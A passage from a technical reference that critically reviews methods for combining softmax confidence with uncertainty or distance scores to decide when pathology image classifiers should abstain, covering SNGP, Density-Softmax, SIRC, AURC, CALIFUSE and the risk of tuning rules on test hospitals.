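Shrinkage can also move an image only so far in the ranking. A tumour patch that the network scores at 0.02 can rise past other low-scoring patches, but never past one that scores above 0.5. If every image has the same variance, the ranking doesn't change at all, because shrinkage then divides every logit by the same constant. This is temperature scaling, a common calibration method, and it only changes which threshold gives which predictions.

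With more than two classes, the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Dividing all of an image's logits by the same number doesn't change the prediction, as *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* points out for its own method. The prediction can change if each class has its own variance. For example, if A and B in the table were two classes for one image instead of two images, dividing each logit by its own factor would change the predicted class from A to B.

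### SNGP and Density-Softmax

Two well-known methods combine a similar scaling with changes to how the network is trained. Both have reported accuracy gains on shifted images, but these gains may come from the training changes rather than the uncertainty estimates.

The first is SNGP, the distance-aware network described earlier. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, start from the question of how to predict when an image may be unlike anything in the training data. If nothing is known about the correct label of such images, the safest prediction in the worst case is

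p = P(familiar) × (the model's prediction) + P(unfamiliar) × (equal probability for every class).

Mixing the softmax scores with equal probabilities for every class lowers the confidence without changing which class comes first. With two classes, a score of 0.88 becomes 0.69 if the image has a 50% chance of being familiar.

SNGP approximates this behaviour by dividing the logits by √(1 + λv), where λ is usually π/8 and v grows with distance from the training data. In experiments with many classes, Liu and colleagues used one variance for all the classes of an image, so this step cannot change the predicted class. Any difference in accuracy must come from training, through either the limit on distortion or the new final layer.

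*Density-Softmax* (Bui and Liu, 2024) instead multiplies all the logits by a density between 0 and 1. The density is close to 1 when an image's features resemble those of the training images and approaches 0 when they don't. With two classes and a density of 0.2, a logit difference of 2 shrinks to 0.4 and the score falls from 0.88 to 0.60. The predicted class again stays the same, unless the density rounds to zero.

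Bui and Liu train a Density-Softmax model in three steps. They first train the network with a penalty for large changes in an image's features when the image changes only slightly. They then freeze the part that computes the features and fit the density model to those features. Finally, they retrain the last layer with the density factor in place. The first and third steps can both change the predicted labels.

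Both papers tested their methods on everyday photographs with added noise, blur and other artificial damage, not on medical images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger pictures in 1,000 classes. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the damaged images.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: plain network | 79.0 | 55.0 | 40.5 |
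| Liu and colleagues: SNGP | 79.3 | 55.3 | 41.1 |
| Liu and colleagues: deep ensemble | 80.4 | 57.6 | 44.9 |
| Bui and Liu: plain network | 76.1 | 51.4 | 40.5 |
| Bui and Liu: Density-Softmax | 79.2 | 54.7 | 44.6 |
| Bui and Liu: deep ensemble | 77.9 | 54.1 | 44.9 |

SNGP improves accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, but it greatly improves calibration. On damaged CIFAR-100 images, its expected calibration error is 0.060, compared with 0.258 for the plain network. These results fit a method that mostly rescales confidence. Liu and colleagues also tested the new final layer without the limit on distortion. On damaged ImageNet images, this version's accuracy was 41.3%, slightly higher than full SNGP's, so even the small accuracy gain on those images seems to come from training a different final layer. The low F1 that Tchokponhoue and colleagues found for SNGP on lymph-node slides probably comes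 from training too.

Density-Softmax has larger gains, of 3.1 to 4.1 points. Bui and Liu's experiments suggest that training causes these gains. Removing the penalty from the first step lowered accuracy on images with the strongest defocus blur from 91.2% to 78.6%. They report that removing the density raised calibration error on undamaged CIFAR-10 images from 0.01 to 0.03. A hospital that added a density factor to a trained classifier would therefore get more cautious scores but the same predicted classes.

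The gains on the two CIFAR collections are also less impressive next to the other paper's results. Liu and colleagues used the same network design, and their plain network scored 79.0% and 55.0%, about the same as Density-Softmax. Differences in the training recipe or the damaged images could explain this, but either way the choice of baseline matters as much as the method. The two baselines are identical on ImageNet, so the 4.1-point gain there is more convincing.

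### Averaging several predictors

Deep ensembles improve accuracy in all six comparisons in the table, by 1.4 to 4.4 points. Each additional network provides a score that favours one class or the other, which a variance or a density does not. If one network gives a patch 0.4 and another gives it 0.9, the average is 0.65 and the label changes from the first network's "healthy" to "tumour". The second network adds evidence about the class that rescaling the first network's logit could not provide.

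This helps only if the networks make different mistakes, which was probably rare for the missed lobular tumours in the 2022 study.

One can also give the more confident predictors more weight:

weighted average = Σ cᵢpᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Here pᵢ is the score from predictor i and cᵢ is its confidence. One choice for cᵢ is 1 minus the entropy in bits, which is 0 at a score of 0.5 and rises to 1 at a score of 0 or 1. Suppose three networks give a patch scores of 0.95, 0.25 and 0.25. The simple average is 0.48, so the patch counts as healthy. The entropy weights are 0.71, 0.19 and 0.19, and the weighted average is 0.71, so the patch counts as tumour. The weighting improves the prediction only if the confident network is more likely to be right, and overconfidence at a new hospital can make it less likely to be right.

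With only two predictors and two classes, this kind of weighting never changes a label at 0.5. When the two scores are on opposite sides of 0.5, the one further away already decides the simple average, and it also gets the larger weight. Weighting can then only make the score more extreme. (The example and this argument are this reference's own.)

Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested confidence weighting across two ultrasound devices in *Robust Cross-Domain Generalization Using Unlabeled Target Data with Source-Domain Supervision*. The task was segmentation, labelling each pixel of a child's wrist scan as bone or background, so the results may not carry over to classifying whole images. They trained on labelled images from one device and only unlabelled images from the other. Two networks first learned from the unlabelled images, one by filling in hidden parts and the other by telling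 images apart, and then trained on the labelled ones.

Zhou and colleagues merged the two networks using weights based on entropy, after comparing these with weights based on the margin between the two class probabilities and with a simple average. On the new device, the two networks alone had Dice scores of 0.712 and 0.718, and the entropy-weighted combination had 0.722. A network that had never seen images from the new device scored 0.661, so almost all of the improvement came from learning from those images. Merging added 0.004 to the better network's score. Merging two training runs of the better kind of network gave 0.720, so about half of that gain didn't require two different kinds. The 318 test images came from only 17 patients.

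Zhou and colleagues state that weighting was significantly better than the simple average, but they don't report a Dice score for the simple average. Their formula also makes the comparison hard to interpret. As printed, it is

merged score = ½ (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂),

without dividing by the sum of the weights. They first rescale each network's confidences to run from 0 to 1 within each batch of images, and then apply a threshold of 0.5. If both networks give a pixel 0.8, the entropy-based confidence is about 0.28 and the merged score is 0.22, so the pixel counts as background although both networks call it bone. By this reference's calculation, when the two networks agree, the formula is equivalent to raising the threshold on their shared score from 0.5 to about 0.91. (This assumes that the batch contains both completely certain and completely uncertain pixels.)

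Their software may divide by the sum after all, since they also plot each network's relative weight. If it doesn't, any advantage over the simple average could come from marking fewer pixels as bone rather than from giving more weight to the right network.

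## Combining the two numbers to decide when to abstain

Abstention doesn't change any labels, so any gain comes from better choosing which cases to send to a pathologist. u helps with this choice if, among patches with the same softmax confidence (the larger of the two class scores), it is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues measured how well u alone ranks errors, but not whether combining u with confidence ranks them better than confidence alone.

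### Coverage and AURC in ten patches

An abstention rule ranks predictions from most to least trusted and accepts those above a cut-off. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. In the invented example below, a classifier labelled ten patches and got D, H and J wrong. Confidence alone ranks the patches in order from A to J. A combined score leaves the labels unchanged but moves D, a confident mistake, from fourth place to ninth.

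| Patches accepted | Last one added, by confidence | Error rate | Last one added, by combined score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | A | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | B | 0 |
| 3 | C | 0 | C | 0 |
| 4 | D (wrong) | 0.25 | E | 0 |
| 5 | E | 0.20 | F | 0 |
| 6 | F | 0.17 | G | 0 |
| 7 | G | 0.14 | H (wrong) | 0.14 |
| 8 | H (wrong) | 0.25 | I | 0.13 |
| 9 | I | 0.22 | D (wrong) | 0.22 |
| 10 | J (wrong) | 0.30 | J (wrong) | 0.30 |

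AURC is the average of the error rates in a column. It is 0.153 for confidence and 0.079 for the combined score. A perfect ranking of these patches would have an AURC of 0.065, and random rankings would average 0.30, the overall error rate. Even a large improvement in AURC may not help at a particular coverage. If the laboratory sent three of the ten patches to a pathologist, one of the remaining seven would be misclassified under either ranking.

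AURC became a common metric partly because of *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, in which Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) wanted a single number covering both how many mistakes a classifier makes and how well a score finds them. AURC therefore also falls when the classifier becomes more accurate, so it compares two scores fairly only if the predicted labels are the same for both.

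AURC also gives a lot of weight to confident mistakes. Patch D accounts for about 72% of the 0.153. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weight excessive and propose dividing the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all patches, not just the accepted ones. They call the average of this ratio over all coverages AUGRC. In the example, AUGRC falls from 0.11 to 0.07, a drop of 36%, compared with 48% for AURC. On a benchmark of 13 scores and six datasets, switching to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five datasets. Most of the results below are in AURC, so small differences between methods may not hold under a different metric.

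### Sums and products

Let S1 be the softmax confidence and S2 a second score that is higher for images resembling the training data, such as a negated feature distance. The simplest combinations are a weighted sum, S1 + cS2, and a product, S1 × S2. ViM and GradNorm, two published methods for detecting unfamiliar images, use the sum and the product respectively.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain that these combinations can do harm because S2 may have nothing to do with whether a prediction on a familiar image is right. They tested two such scores on a network trained to recognise 200 classes of everyday objects. One was the size of the feature vector, and the other, the residual, was the part of that vector outside the main directions of the training features. Their ROC-AUCs for finding mistakes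 on familiar classes were 0.481 and 0.476, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.904 for softmax confidence. Adding such a score to S1 makes the ranking of predictions noisier.

The following calculation, which is this reference's own, shows how much an uninformative S2 can change the ranking. Take two patches with confidences of 0.99 and 0.90, which if calibrated mean error rates of 1% and 10%. Suppose S2 is measured in standard deviations, is unrelated to correctness and is added to the confidence with a weight of 0.1. The riskier patch ranks above the safer one if its S2 is at least 0.9 higher, which happens for about 26% of random pairs when S2 follows a bell curve. If the two scores are multiplied instead, the riskier patch only needs an S2 that is more than 10% higher. With a product, adding a constant to every S2 value can also change the ranking.

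ViM and GradNorm detected mistakes less well than softmax confidence, with ROC-AUCs of 0.806 and 0.602. ViM's lower score comes mainly from replacing softmax confidence with another function of the logits, which scores only 0.821 by itself, rather than from the sum.

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis designed a formula that mostly keeps the softmax ranking unless S2 is unusually low. They call it Softmax Information Retaining Combination, or SIRC:

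C = −(Smax − S1)(1 + exp(−b(S2 − a)))

Smax is the highest possible value of S1, which is 1 for softmax confidence. A higher C means a more trusted prediction. Two settings, a and b, come from familiar data without any labels. The first, a, is the mean of S2 minus three standard deviations, and b is 1 divided by the standard deviation. For a patch with S1 = 0.9, the formula gives:

| S2 | Exponential term | C |
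|---|---|---|
| At its mean | 0.05 | −0.105 |
| Three standard deviations below | 1 | −0.2 |
| Six standard deviations below | 20.1 | −2.1 |

If the patch's S2 is three standard deviations below the mean, it ranks level with a patch that has an average S2 and a confidence of 0.81. If its S2 is six standard deviations below, it ranks below every patch with an average S2, because even the lowest possible confidence with two classes, 0.5, gives such a patch a combined score of −0.52.

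SIRC preserves the softmax ranking better than a product of the two scores does, because it multiplies the shortfall from full confidence instead of the confidence itself. Patches with confidences of 0.99 and 0.90 have shortfalls of 0.01 and 0.10, which differ by a factor of ten. The more confident patch would need an S2 more than five standard deviations below the mean to rank level with the other patch if that one had an average S2. However, this limits what SIRC can correct. If S1 is exactly 1, C is 0 whatever S2 is, and a patch with a confidence of 0.999999 and an S2 ten standard deviations below the mean still ranks with ordinary patches at 0.999. These comparisons are this reference's own calculations. Softmax scores can be that extreme for images far from the training data, where a second score is most needed.

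Tests with the 200-class network measured how well SIRC separated correct predictions on familiar classes from images of classes the network had never seen. Combining confidence with the residual raised the average ROC-AUC for this task over nine image collections from 0.910 to 0.926, and lowered the ROC-AUC for detecting misclassified images of familiar classes by less than 0.002. The gain depended heavily on how much the unfamiliar images differed from the familiar classes. ROC-AUC rose from 0.893 to 0.982 on random noise, but fell from 0.856 to 0.855 on classes closely related to the familiar ones.

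### A new scanner is not a new class

An image from an unfamiliar class always gets a wrong label because the right one isn't available, so detecting that the image is unfamiliar also detects an error. A new scanner changes how tissue looks but not the classes, and most predictions can still be right. At a threshold of 0.5, the network in the 2022 pathology study labelled 91.8% of the Swedish patches correctly, so rejecting them for their unfamiliar appearance would have discarded mostly correct predictions. Xia and Bouganis treat this kind of shift as a different problem and leave it to future work.

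A calculation made for this reference assumes that a new hospital's scanner lowers S2 by six standard deviations for every patch, leaving the spread of S2 unchanged. At the source hospital, a patch one standard deviation below the average S2 has a shortfall multiplier about 11% larger than a patch one standard deviation above it. At the new hospital, the same comparison around the new, lower average gives a multiplier 6.6 times as large. SIRC can then rank a patch with a confidence of 0.98 below one with a confidence of 0.90, so it no longer protects the softmax ranking. Recalculating a and b from unlabelled patches at the new hospital would restore this protection, but would also remove any sign in the scores that the images had changed overall.

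### When a sum is the right formula

Theory is kinder to sums than Xia and Bouganis's experiments are. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, asked which abstention rule is best when some images come from unfamiliar classes. They proved that one can rank images by

r + w × g,

and withhold those with the highest values. Here r is the chance that the label would be wrong if the image were familiar, and g is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the image is among unfamiliar images than among familiar ones. The weight w depends on how costly it is to accept an unfamiliar image and on the minimum share of familiar images that the rule must accept. If the two kinds of mistake matter equally and the rule must accept 90% of familiar images, w is 0.9. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a rule of the same form,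 with a softmax-error term plus a density-ratio term.

Given the true values of r and g, the sum is optimal and SIRC is not. But a feature distance or the size of a feature vector is not a likelihood ratio, so simply adding it gives it an arbitrary influence.

The true g depends on what the unfamiliar images look like. Franc and colleagues also proved that no method can be guaranteed to learn a near-optimal rule from familiar data alone for every possible kind of unfamiliar data. Their own method also uses unlabelled images from where the classifier will be used, which a hospital could easily collect. For a new scanner, however, g would mark nearly all patches as unfamiliar, and the rule penalizes accepting any unfamiliar image, even one the classifier labels correctly.

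### Ranking by likelihood ratio

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) divide images only by whether the classifier labels them correctly, not by whether they are familiar. Let p_c(x) be the density of image x among correctly labelled images and p_w(x) its density among wrongly labelled ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses, ranking images by p_c(x)/p_w(x) is best, in the sense that any other rule that withholds the same share of correct predictions accepts at least as many wrong ones.

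The softmax confidence already gives this ranking if it equals the true chance that the label is correct. The argument has three steps.

1. Let q(x) be the chance that the label of image x is correct, and π the classifier's overall accuracy. Bayes' rule gives q/(1 − q) = (p_c/p_w) × π/(1 − π).
2. Since π is the same for every image, q rises exactly when the likelihood ratio rises.
3. If the confidence equals q for every image, it therefore ranks images in the same order as the likelihood ratio.

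For example, at 90% accuracy, a patch with a confidence of 0.90 has a likelihood ratio of 1, and one with a confidence of 0.99 has a ratio of 11.

Heng and Soh's theorem requires the confidence to be right for each individual image. This is stronger than ordinary calibration, which only requires that 80% of all labels with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Half of the patches with that confidence might have a low u and be labelled correctly 95% of the time, while the other half have a high u and are labelled correctly 65% of the time. The confidence would then be calibrated in the ordinary sense, but u would still improve the ranking.

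A loss of calibration does not always mean that a second score can improve the ranking. If a new scanner makes the network overconfident but keeps the order of the confidences, the ranking is as good as before. An uneven change in the confidences does more harm. In an example made up for this report, a scanner again lowers the tumour logit by 2 for every patch, and the scores were calibrated at the source hospital. Two patches at the new hospital score 0.27 and 0.73, so the classifier labels one healthy and the other tumour, both with a confidence of 0.73. Their scores at the source hospital would have been 0.73 and 0.95, so the "healthy" label is right only 27% of the time and the "tumour" label 95% of the time. Feature distance might not help here, because the scanner has moved both patches by the same amount. Correcting the logit would fix both the labels and the ranking.

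### What the lemma on sums assumes

Heng and Soh offer a lemma to justify adding two scores. They assume that each score is optimal, meaning that it ranks images in the order of some likelihood ratio. The sum s₁ + λs₂ then ranks images by the first ratio times the second ratio raised to the power λ. They conclude that the sum is also optimal, provided that the densities of correct and wrong predictions have the matching product form.

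The lemma depends almost entirely on that proviso. There is only one true pair of densities, p_c and p_w. If both scores ranked images by the true ratio, they would give the same order, and combining them would change nothing. The lemma therefore has to assume that each score has its own pair of densities and that the true pair is their product. This would be reasonable with λ = 1 if the two scores were independent sources of evidence about whether a label is correct. But softmax confidence and feature distance are computed from the same features, so they are unlikely to be independent. The lemma also holds for any λ, including negative values, so it doesn't help in choosing λ.

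The proof also wrongly assumes that replacing each score with the logarithm of its likelihood ratio preserves the order of the images. The order stays the same for each score separately, but it can change for their sum. Suppose image A has likelihood ratios of 1 and 10, and image B has 4 and 4. Adding the ratios ranks A first, 11 to 8, while adding their logarithms ranks B first, 2.77 to 2.30. The lemma therefore applies only to scores that are already on a logarithmic scale. The difference between the two largest logits is on such a scale when there are two classes, but softmax confidence isn't. Heng and Soh say that their assumptions are meant to clarify the structure of a good score and need not hold in practice, so the case for the sum rests on their experiments.

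### Results on altered photographs

Heng and Soh's main combination adds a new distance measure to the logit margin, the difference between the two largest logits. This measure is the distance to training images the classifier got wrong minus the distance to those it got right. If a scanner moves all patches in the same direction, part of the change may cancel out in the subtraction, though Heng and Soh did not test this on scanners.

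The table shows AURC for three classifiers on a mix of ImageNet photographs and copies damaged by strong blur, noise, simulated weather and digital artefacts. CLIP matches images to text, EVA is a large modern classifier, and ResNet-50 is an older classifier trained only on ImageNet.

| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.151 | 0.064 | 0.226 |
| Logit margin | 0.126 | 0.055 | 0.224 |
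| Mahalanobis distance | 0.176 | 0.068 | 0.583 |
| Difference of Mahalanobis distances | 0.125 | 0.055 | 0.273 |
| Margin plus difference of distances | 0.111 | 0.051 | 0.219 |
| SIRC | 0.221 | 0.068 | 0.405 |

The sum is the best score in the table for every classifier. For EVA, about 70% of the improvement over softmax confidence comes from switching to the logit margin. That switch would not help with tumour detection, because with two classes the margin is the logarithm of confidence/(1 − confidence) and so ranks patches exactly as confidence does. Adding the distances to the margin lowers AURC by a further 12% for CLIP, 7% for EVA and 2% for ResNet-50.

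Even those gains may not carry over to a hospital. The test mixes clean and damaged photographs, and the classifier gets the damaged ones wrong more often, so a distance can improve the ranking just by separating the damaged photographs from the clean ones. A hospital with a single new scanner has no such mixture. The method also needs enough training images that the classifier got wrong, and a network that fits its training set almost perfectly gets few of them wrong.

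Heng and Soh recommend choosing the weight on a validation set, and found it simplest to balance the sizes of the two terms. Their weight on the logit-based score ranged from 0.05 to 10,000, depending on the model and the distance. When they varied the weight for one combination on undamaged ImageNet photographs, the results were not very sensitive to it. Balancing sizes needs no labels, but if the new scanner makes all distances larger, a weight chosen at the source hospital will no longer balance the terms at the target.

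The SIRC results look doubtful. With ResNet-50 on undamaged photographs, SIRC had an AURC of 0.189, almost twice the 0.097 for softmax confidence. SIRC should stay close to the softmax ranking on familiar data, and it did in Xia and Bouganis's tests. Its settings a and b may not have matched the scale of S2 in this experiment, so the poor scores are weak evidence against the formula.

### Logistic regression with a distance

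Another option is to fit the weights to labelled data. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of several signals and converts it to an estimated probability of error. Gogulapati (2026) tried this in *ShiftGuard* on CIFAR-10, with a network that was 92.9% accurate. One signal was the distance from an image's features to the average features of its predicted class. The regression was fitted on 1,000 labelled images, 76 of which the network had misclassified. Every score was evaluated against the same labels on 10,000 test images.

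| Score | ROC-AUC for detecting errors |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.9230 |
| Entropy | 0.9233 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.9235 |
| Feature distance | 0.8224 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 0.8814 |

Adding the distance made the ranking clearly worse, although the regression could have given it a weight of zero. Gogulapati suggests that the objective may be partly responsible, because logistic regression fits the probabilities of errors and doesn't directly optimise their ranking. The fitted weights may also explain the result, because an increase of one standard deviation in distance multiplies the estimated odds of error by 1.8, however confident the network is. Most CIFAR-10 images probably have an entropy close to zero, and among these the distance would outweigh small but informative differences in confidence. Any weighted sum has this problem. Using the logit margin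 instead of the confidence as an input might reduce it, since the margin spreads out the scores near 1.

Gogulapati also looked for cut-offs that would guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 5% among accepted images. With 1,000 labelled images for setting the cut-off, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images and the three-signal score accepted 80.6%, so the three-signal score would have sent about 420 more images to a person. The actual error rates among accepted images were 2.1% and 2.2% respectively. With only 250 labelled images, no cut-off on the three-signal score could guarantee 5%. The guarantee is strict because it corrects for the 315 rules that the study considered. By this reference's calculation, a rule would have to accept at least 171 of the 250 images, even if it made no mistakes on them.

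The ShiftGuard experiment used one training run and one basic distance measure, and it included no domain shift. It is therefore good evidence that adding a second signal can worsen a strong softmax ranking, but not that this would happen at a new hospital. The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same population as the labelled ones.

### Disagreement between foundation models

The best result for combining signals in pathology comes from CALIFUSE, a system that Shen, Wang and colleagues published in *When Foundation Models Disagree* in November 2026. CALIFUSE uses five pathology foundation models, each with its own trained slide classifier, and averages two confidence scores with equal weights.

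The first score comes from the slide-level predictions. If all five models choose the same class, CALIFUSE keeps the most confident model's prediction. If only some agree, it averages the predictions of the two most confident models in the largest group, and if all five differ, it averages all five predictions. The score is 1 minus the entropy of the result, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The second score takes the mutual information of all five models' predictions for separate parts of the slide and converts it to a confidence in the same way. This score falls when the models disagree and when the predicted class differs between parts of the slide.

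On EBRAINS-30, a task with 30 types of brain tumour, CALIFUSE had an AURC of 0.110, compared with 0.174 for plain averaging and 0.166 for the best single model. Balanced accuracy was almost the same as with plain averaging (0.753 against 0.752), so nearly all the gain came from ranking the errors better. CALIFUSE also had the lowest AURC on the other six tasks. However, it can predict a different class from plain averaging because it combines predictions differently. On one breast cancer task, balanced accuracy fell from 0.835 to 0.819.

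The comparison with plain averaging is less demanding than it sounds. Shen and colleagues averaged the five models' class probabilities to choose a label, but they ranked the slides by the average of the five models' confidence scores, which ignores disagreement about the class. Suppose three models give tumour a score of 0.9 and two give it 0.1. Each model has a confidence of 0.9 in its chosen class, so the average confidence is also 0.9, although the average tumour score is only 0.58. The obvious baseline would rank slides by the confidence or entropy of the averaged prediction, which already reflects the disagreement. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the improvement requires the more complicated formula. They also varied the weight between the two scores but reported only the effect on calibration, so each score's contribution to AURC is unclear too.

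The CALIFUSE experiments did not hold out hospitals either. Five tasks used cross-validation folds that kept each patient's slides together but allowed patients from the same hospital in both training and test data. The two brain tumour tasks used their dataset's official split. CALIFUSE is therefore promising for finding errors on slides similar to those in its training data, but its value under domain shift is unknown.

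### Softmax confidence at a held-out hospital

Jaeger and colleagues' 2022 benchmark, FD-Shifts, included a test on CAMELYON17 patches from a hospital outside the training data. The benchmark compared scores from several research fields that had rarely been tested against each other. The hospital test used both a convolutional network and a vision transformer as classifiers. The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000.

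| Classifier and score | Familiar hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, softmax confidence | 10.1 | 143 |
| Convolutional, MC dropout | 6.9 | 151 |
| Convolutional, ConfidNet | 5.0 | 132 |
| Transformer, softmax confidence | 0.09 | 62.5 |
| Transformer, MC dropout | 0.05 | 304 |
| Transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 1.23 | 95.1 |

ConfidNet adds a part to the network that learns to predict the probability the network gives to the correct class. It did slightly better than softmax confidence at the new hospital, but results there varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten of them for the convolutional network. MC dropout did slightly better than confidence at the familiar hospitals but not at the new one, where it did much worse with the transformer. Mahalanobis distance also did worse than confidence with the transformer. It did better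 on some images unrelated to the training task, such as animals and vehicles shown to a classifier of house numbers, but slightly worse when a classifier of animals and vehicles was shown house numbers. No method in the benchmark beat softmax confidence across the realistic kinds of failure.

Some published comparisons may underestimate how well softmax confidence performs. Computers round very high scores to exactly 1, which leaves those predictions tied. On CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that 32-bit precision raised the transformer's AURC from 0.00095 to 0.0035. On the hospital patches, 32-bit precision made no difference, but saving the logits in 16-bit precision raised the AURC from 0.0010 to 0.0047. They recommend calculating the softmax in 64-bit precision, which adds almost no computation and can matter more than adding a second signal.

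FD-Shifts tested each score by itself and did not add a distance to the softmax confidence. Heng and Soh, Gogulapati, and Shen and colleagues combined signals, but none of them tested the combination at a held-out hospital.

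## Choosing the settings without fitting them to one test hospital

A test at a held-out hospital shows how a combination of s and u will perform elsewhere only if nobody used that hospital's results to design the combination. People can easily use those results by accident when designing a merged score, because they have to choose at least six settings.

| Setting | Choice in the 2022 study | Data that may set it |
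|---|---|---|
| Sampling method | Ensemble, MC dropout and TTA all tested | Labelled source patches, within limits of cost and access to the model |
| Uncertainty measure | Four tested | Labelled source patches |
| Scale, P | 99th percentile of u | Unlabelled patches from the source or, if declared, the target |
| Exponent y, or a weight | 10 | Labelled source patches |
| Direction | High u counts towards tumour | Labelled patches from several source hospitals |
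| Threshold | All values plotted | Labelled source patches, or labelled target patches kept out of the test |

The labelled source patches should come from slides the network did not train on, and preferably from a hospital it did not train on either. A network gets nearly all its training patches right, so they contain too few errors to show what a high u means.

The direction of the uncertainty adjustment needs the most care, because the right direction can reverse from one hospital to the next. If uncertain patches are mostly tumour at some source hospitals and mostly healthy at others, the formula shouldn't use uncertainty to raise or lower their tumour scores.

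### How test data entered the 2022 rule

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues used only the 270 Dutch slides reserved for training and validation to train their networks and to choose the version with the highest validation accuracy from each run. They were less strict with the merged score, because they got the idea for its formula from a scatter plot of the Dutch test patches, coloured by true class. The form and direction of the rule therefore came from the labels of the same patches that supplied the Dutch results. The Swedish patches were not in that plot, so they are a fairer test of both.

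The results for lobular carcinoma have a similar weakness. For that experiment, Pocevičiūtė and colleagues kept only the sample mean uncertainty, computed from the ensemble or from TTA, because these combinations had done consistently well in the earlier experiments. Those experiments included the full Swedish set, which contains the lobular patches.

The paper uses y = 10 throughout and reports no search over other values. If several values were tried and the one with the best test results was kept, the published figures would be too favourable, but it is not known whether this happened.

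The scale P was the 99th percentile of u "in the data", which apparently means the patches being scored. Calculating it requires no labels, and a hospital usually has plenty of unlabelled slides before it starts using a classifier. Using them is legitimate if the researchers declare it and the hospital can do the same in practice. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026), a paper on segmenting scans from new sites and devices, is clear about this and compares its method only with others that do not adapt to unlabelled test data.

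The 2022 test sets may fail the condition about practice, because half of their patches contained tumour. Nobody can balance a set of patches like that without labels. Suppose that 1.9% of tumour patches and 0.1% of healthy patches have an uncertainty above some value. In a balanced set, 1% of all patches exceed it, so that value is P. If only 5% of the hospital's tissue is tumour, just 0.19% of patches exceed it, and the 99th percentile is lower. A lower P gives uncertainty more weight, so the hospital would get more false alarms than the published test suggests. (The example is this reference's own.)

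In *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar classes, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) avoided the problem by fixing their limit on u at its 95th percentile on a validation set of familiar images. About 5% of familiar images then exceed the limit. If 20% of a new hospital's patches exceeded it, that would be a warning that something had changed, whereas a percentile recalculated at the new hospital would flag 5% there too.

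Choosing a rule by its accuracy on the test patches can't be justified in the same way. It requires labels that the hospital would not have, and the chosen rule's accuracy on those patches is no longer an estimate of how it will do elsewhere.

### The best of twelve combinations

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues tested three sampling methods with four measures each, which makes 12 merged scores. Suppose that none of them is really better than s, and that each measured gain is pure noise, following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation d. If the 12 gains are independent, the chance that all of them are below x is

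Φ(x/d)¹²,

where Φ is again the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. The largest gain then averages about 1.6d, even though the true gain is zero. A single useless combination has a 5% chance of appearing to gain more than 1.64d, but the chance that at least one of the 12 does is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

| Useless combinations tried | Average gain of the best one |
|---|---|
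| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0d |
| 8 | 1.4d |
| 12 | 1.6d |
| 60 (for example, 12 with five values of y) | 2.3d |

In the 2022 study, the choice was effectively among eight combinations rather than 12, because the four with MC dropout did so badly that luck could hardly have made one of them the winner.

The gains were also correlated. Every combination used the same s and the same patches, and each set of four measures came from the same predictions. If every pair of gains has correlation r, each gain can be written as

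gainᵢ = d(√r × Z + √(1 − r) × Zᵢ),

with Z shared by all the combinations and Zᵢ specific to one. The shared part raises or lowers all of them together, so it can't help one to win. Only the specific part matters for the choice, and the best of 12 gains 1.6d × √(1 − r) on average. With a correlation of 0.75, that is 0.8d. Correlation does not remove the shared luck, however. If the test slides happen to suit merged scores, all 12 will look good at once.

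The size of d depends on slides more than on patches. Suppose a merged score and s give different labels to 2% of the 39,354 Swedish patches. If the patches were independent and neither score were better, the difference in accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.0007. But the roughly 345 patches from each slide are not independent. With *m* patches per slide and a correlation ρ between patches from the same slide, the variance is larger by a factor of

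1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes this factor about 35. The 39,354 patches then carry as much information as about 1,100 independent ones, and d rises to about 0.004. The best of 12 independent but useless combinations would appear to gain 0.007 in accuracy. By comparison, the best accuracy that the ensemble's merged scores reached on the full Swedish set, at whatever threshold suited them, was 0.004 above the best for s. Gains at a single fixed threshold can be larger, because merging also moves the range of good thresholds. (The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the calculations in this part are this reference's own.)

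In the published results, choosing among the 12 combinations by ROC-AUC on the Dutch patches would have selected the ensemble with entropy, which gained 0.005 over s there. The same combination gained 0.004 on the Swedish patches, which were not used to choose it, so most of the gain probably did not come from the selection. But plain averaging, which has no such settings to choose, gained 0.005 at both hospitals.

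### How the selection rule changed the results in DomainBed

The same problem arose on a larger scale in research on domain generalisation, which means training on several domains to do well on an unseen one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that many papers didn't explain how their settings were chosen, so some settings might have been chosen using the test data. They built a benchmark, DomainBed, to compare nine training methods on seven image collections under the same conditions. For each method and test domain they tried 20 random settings, and they repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

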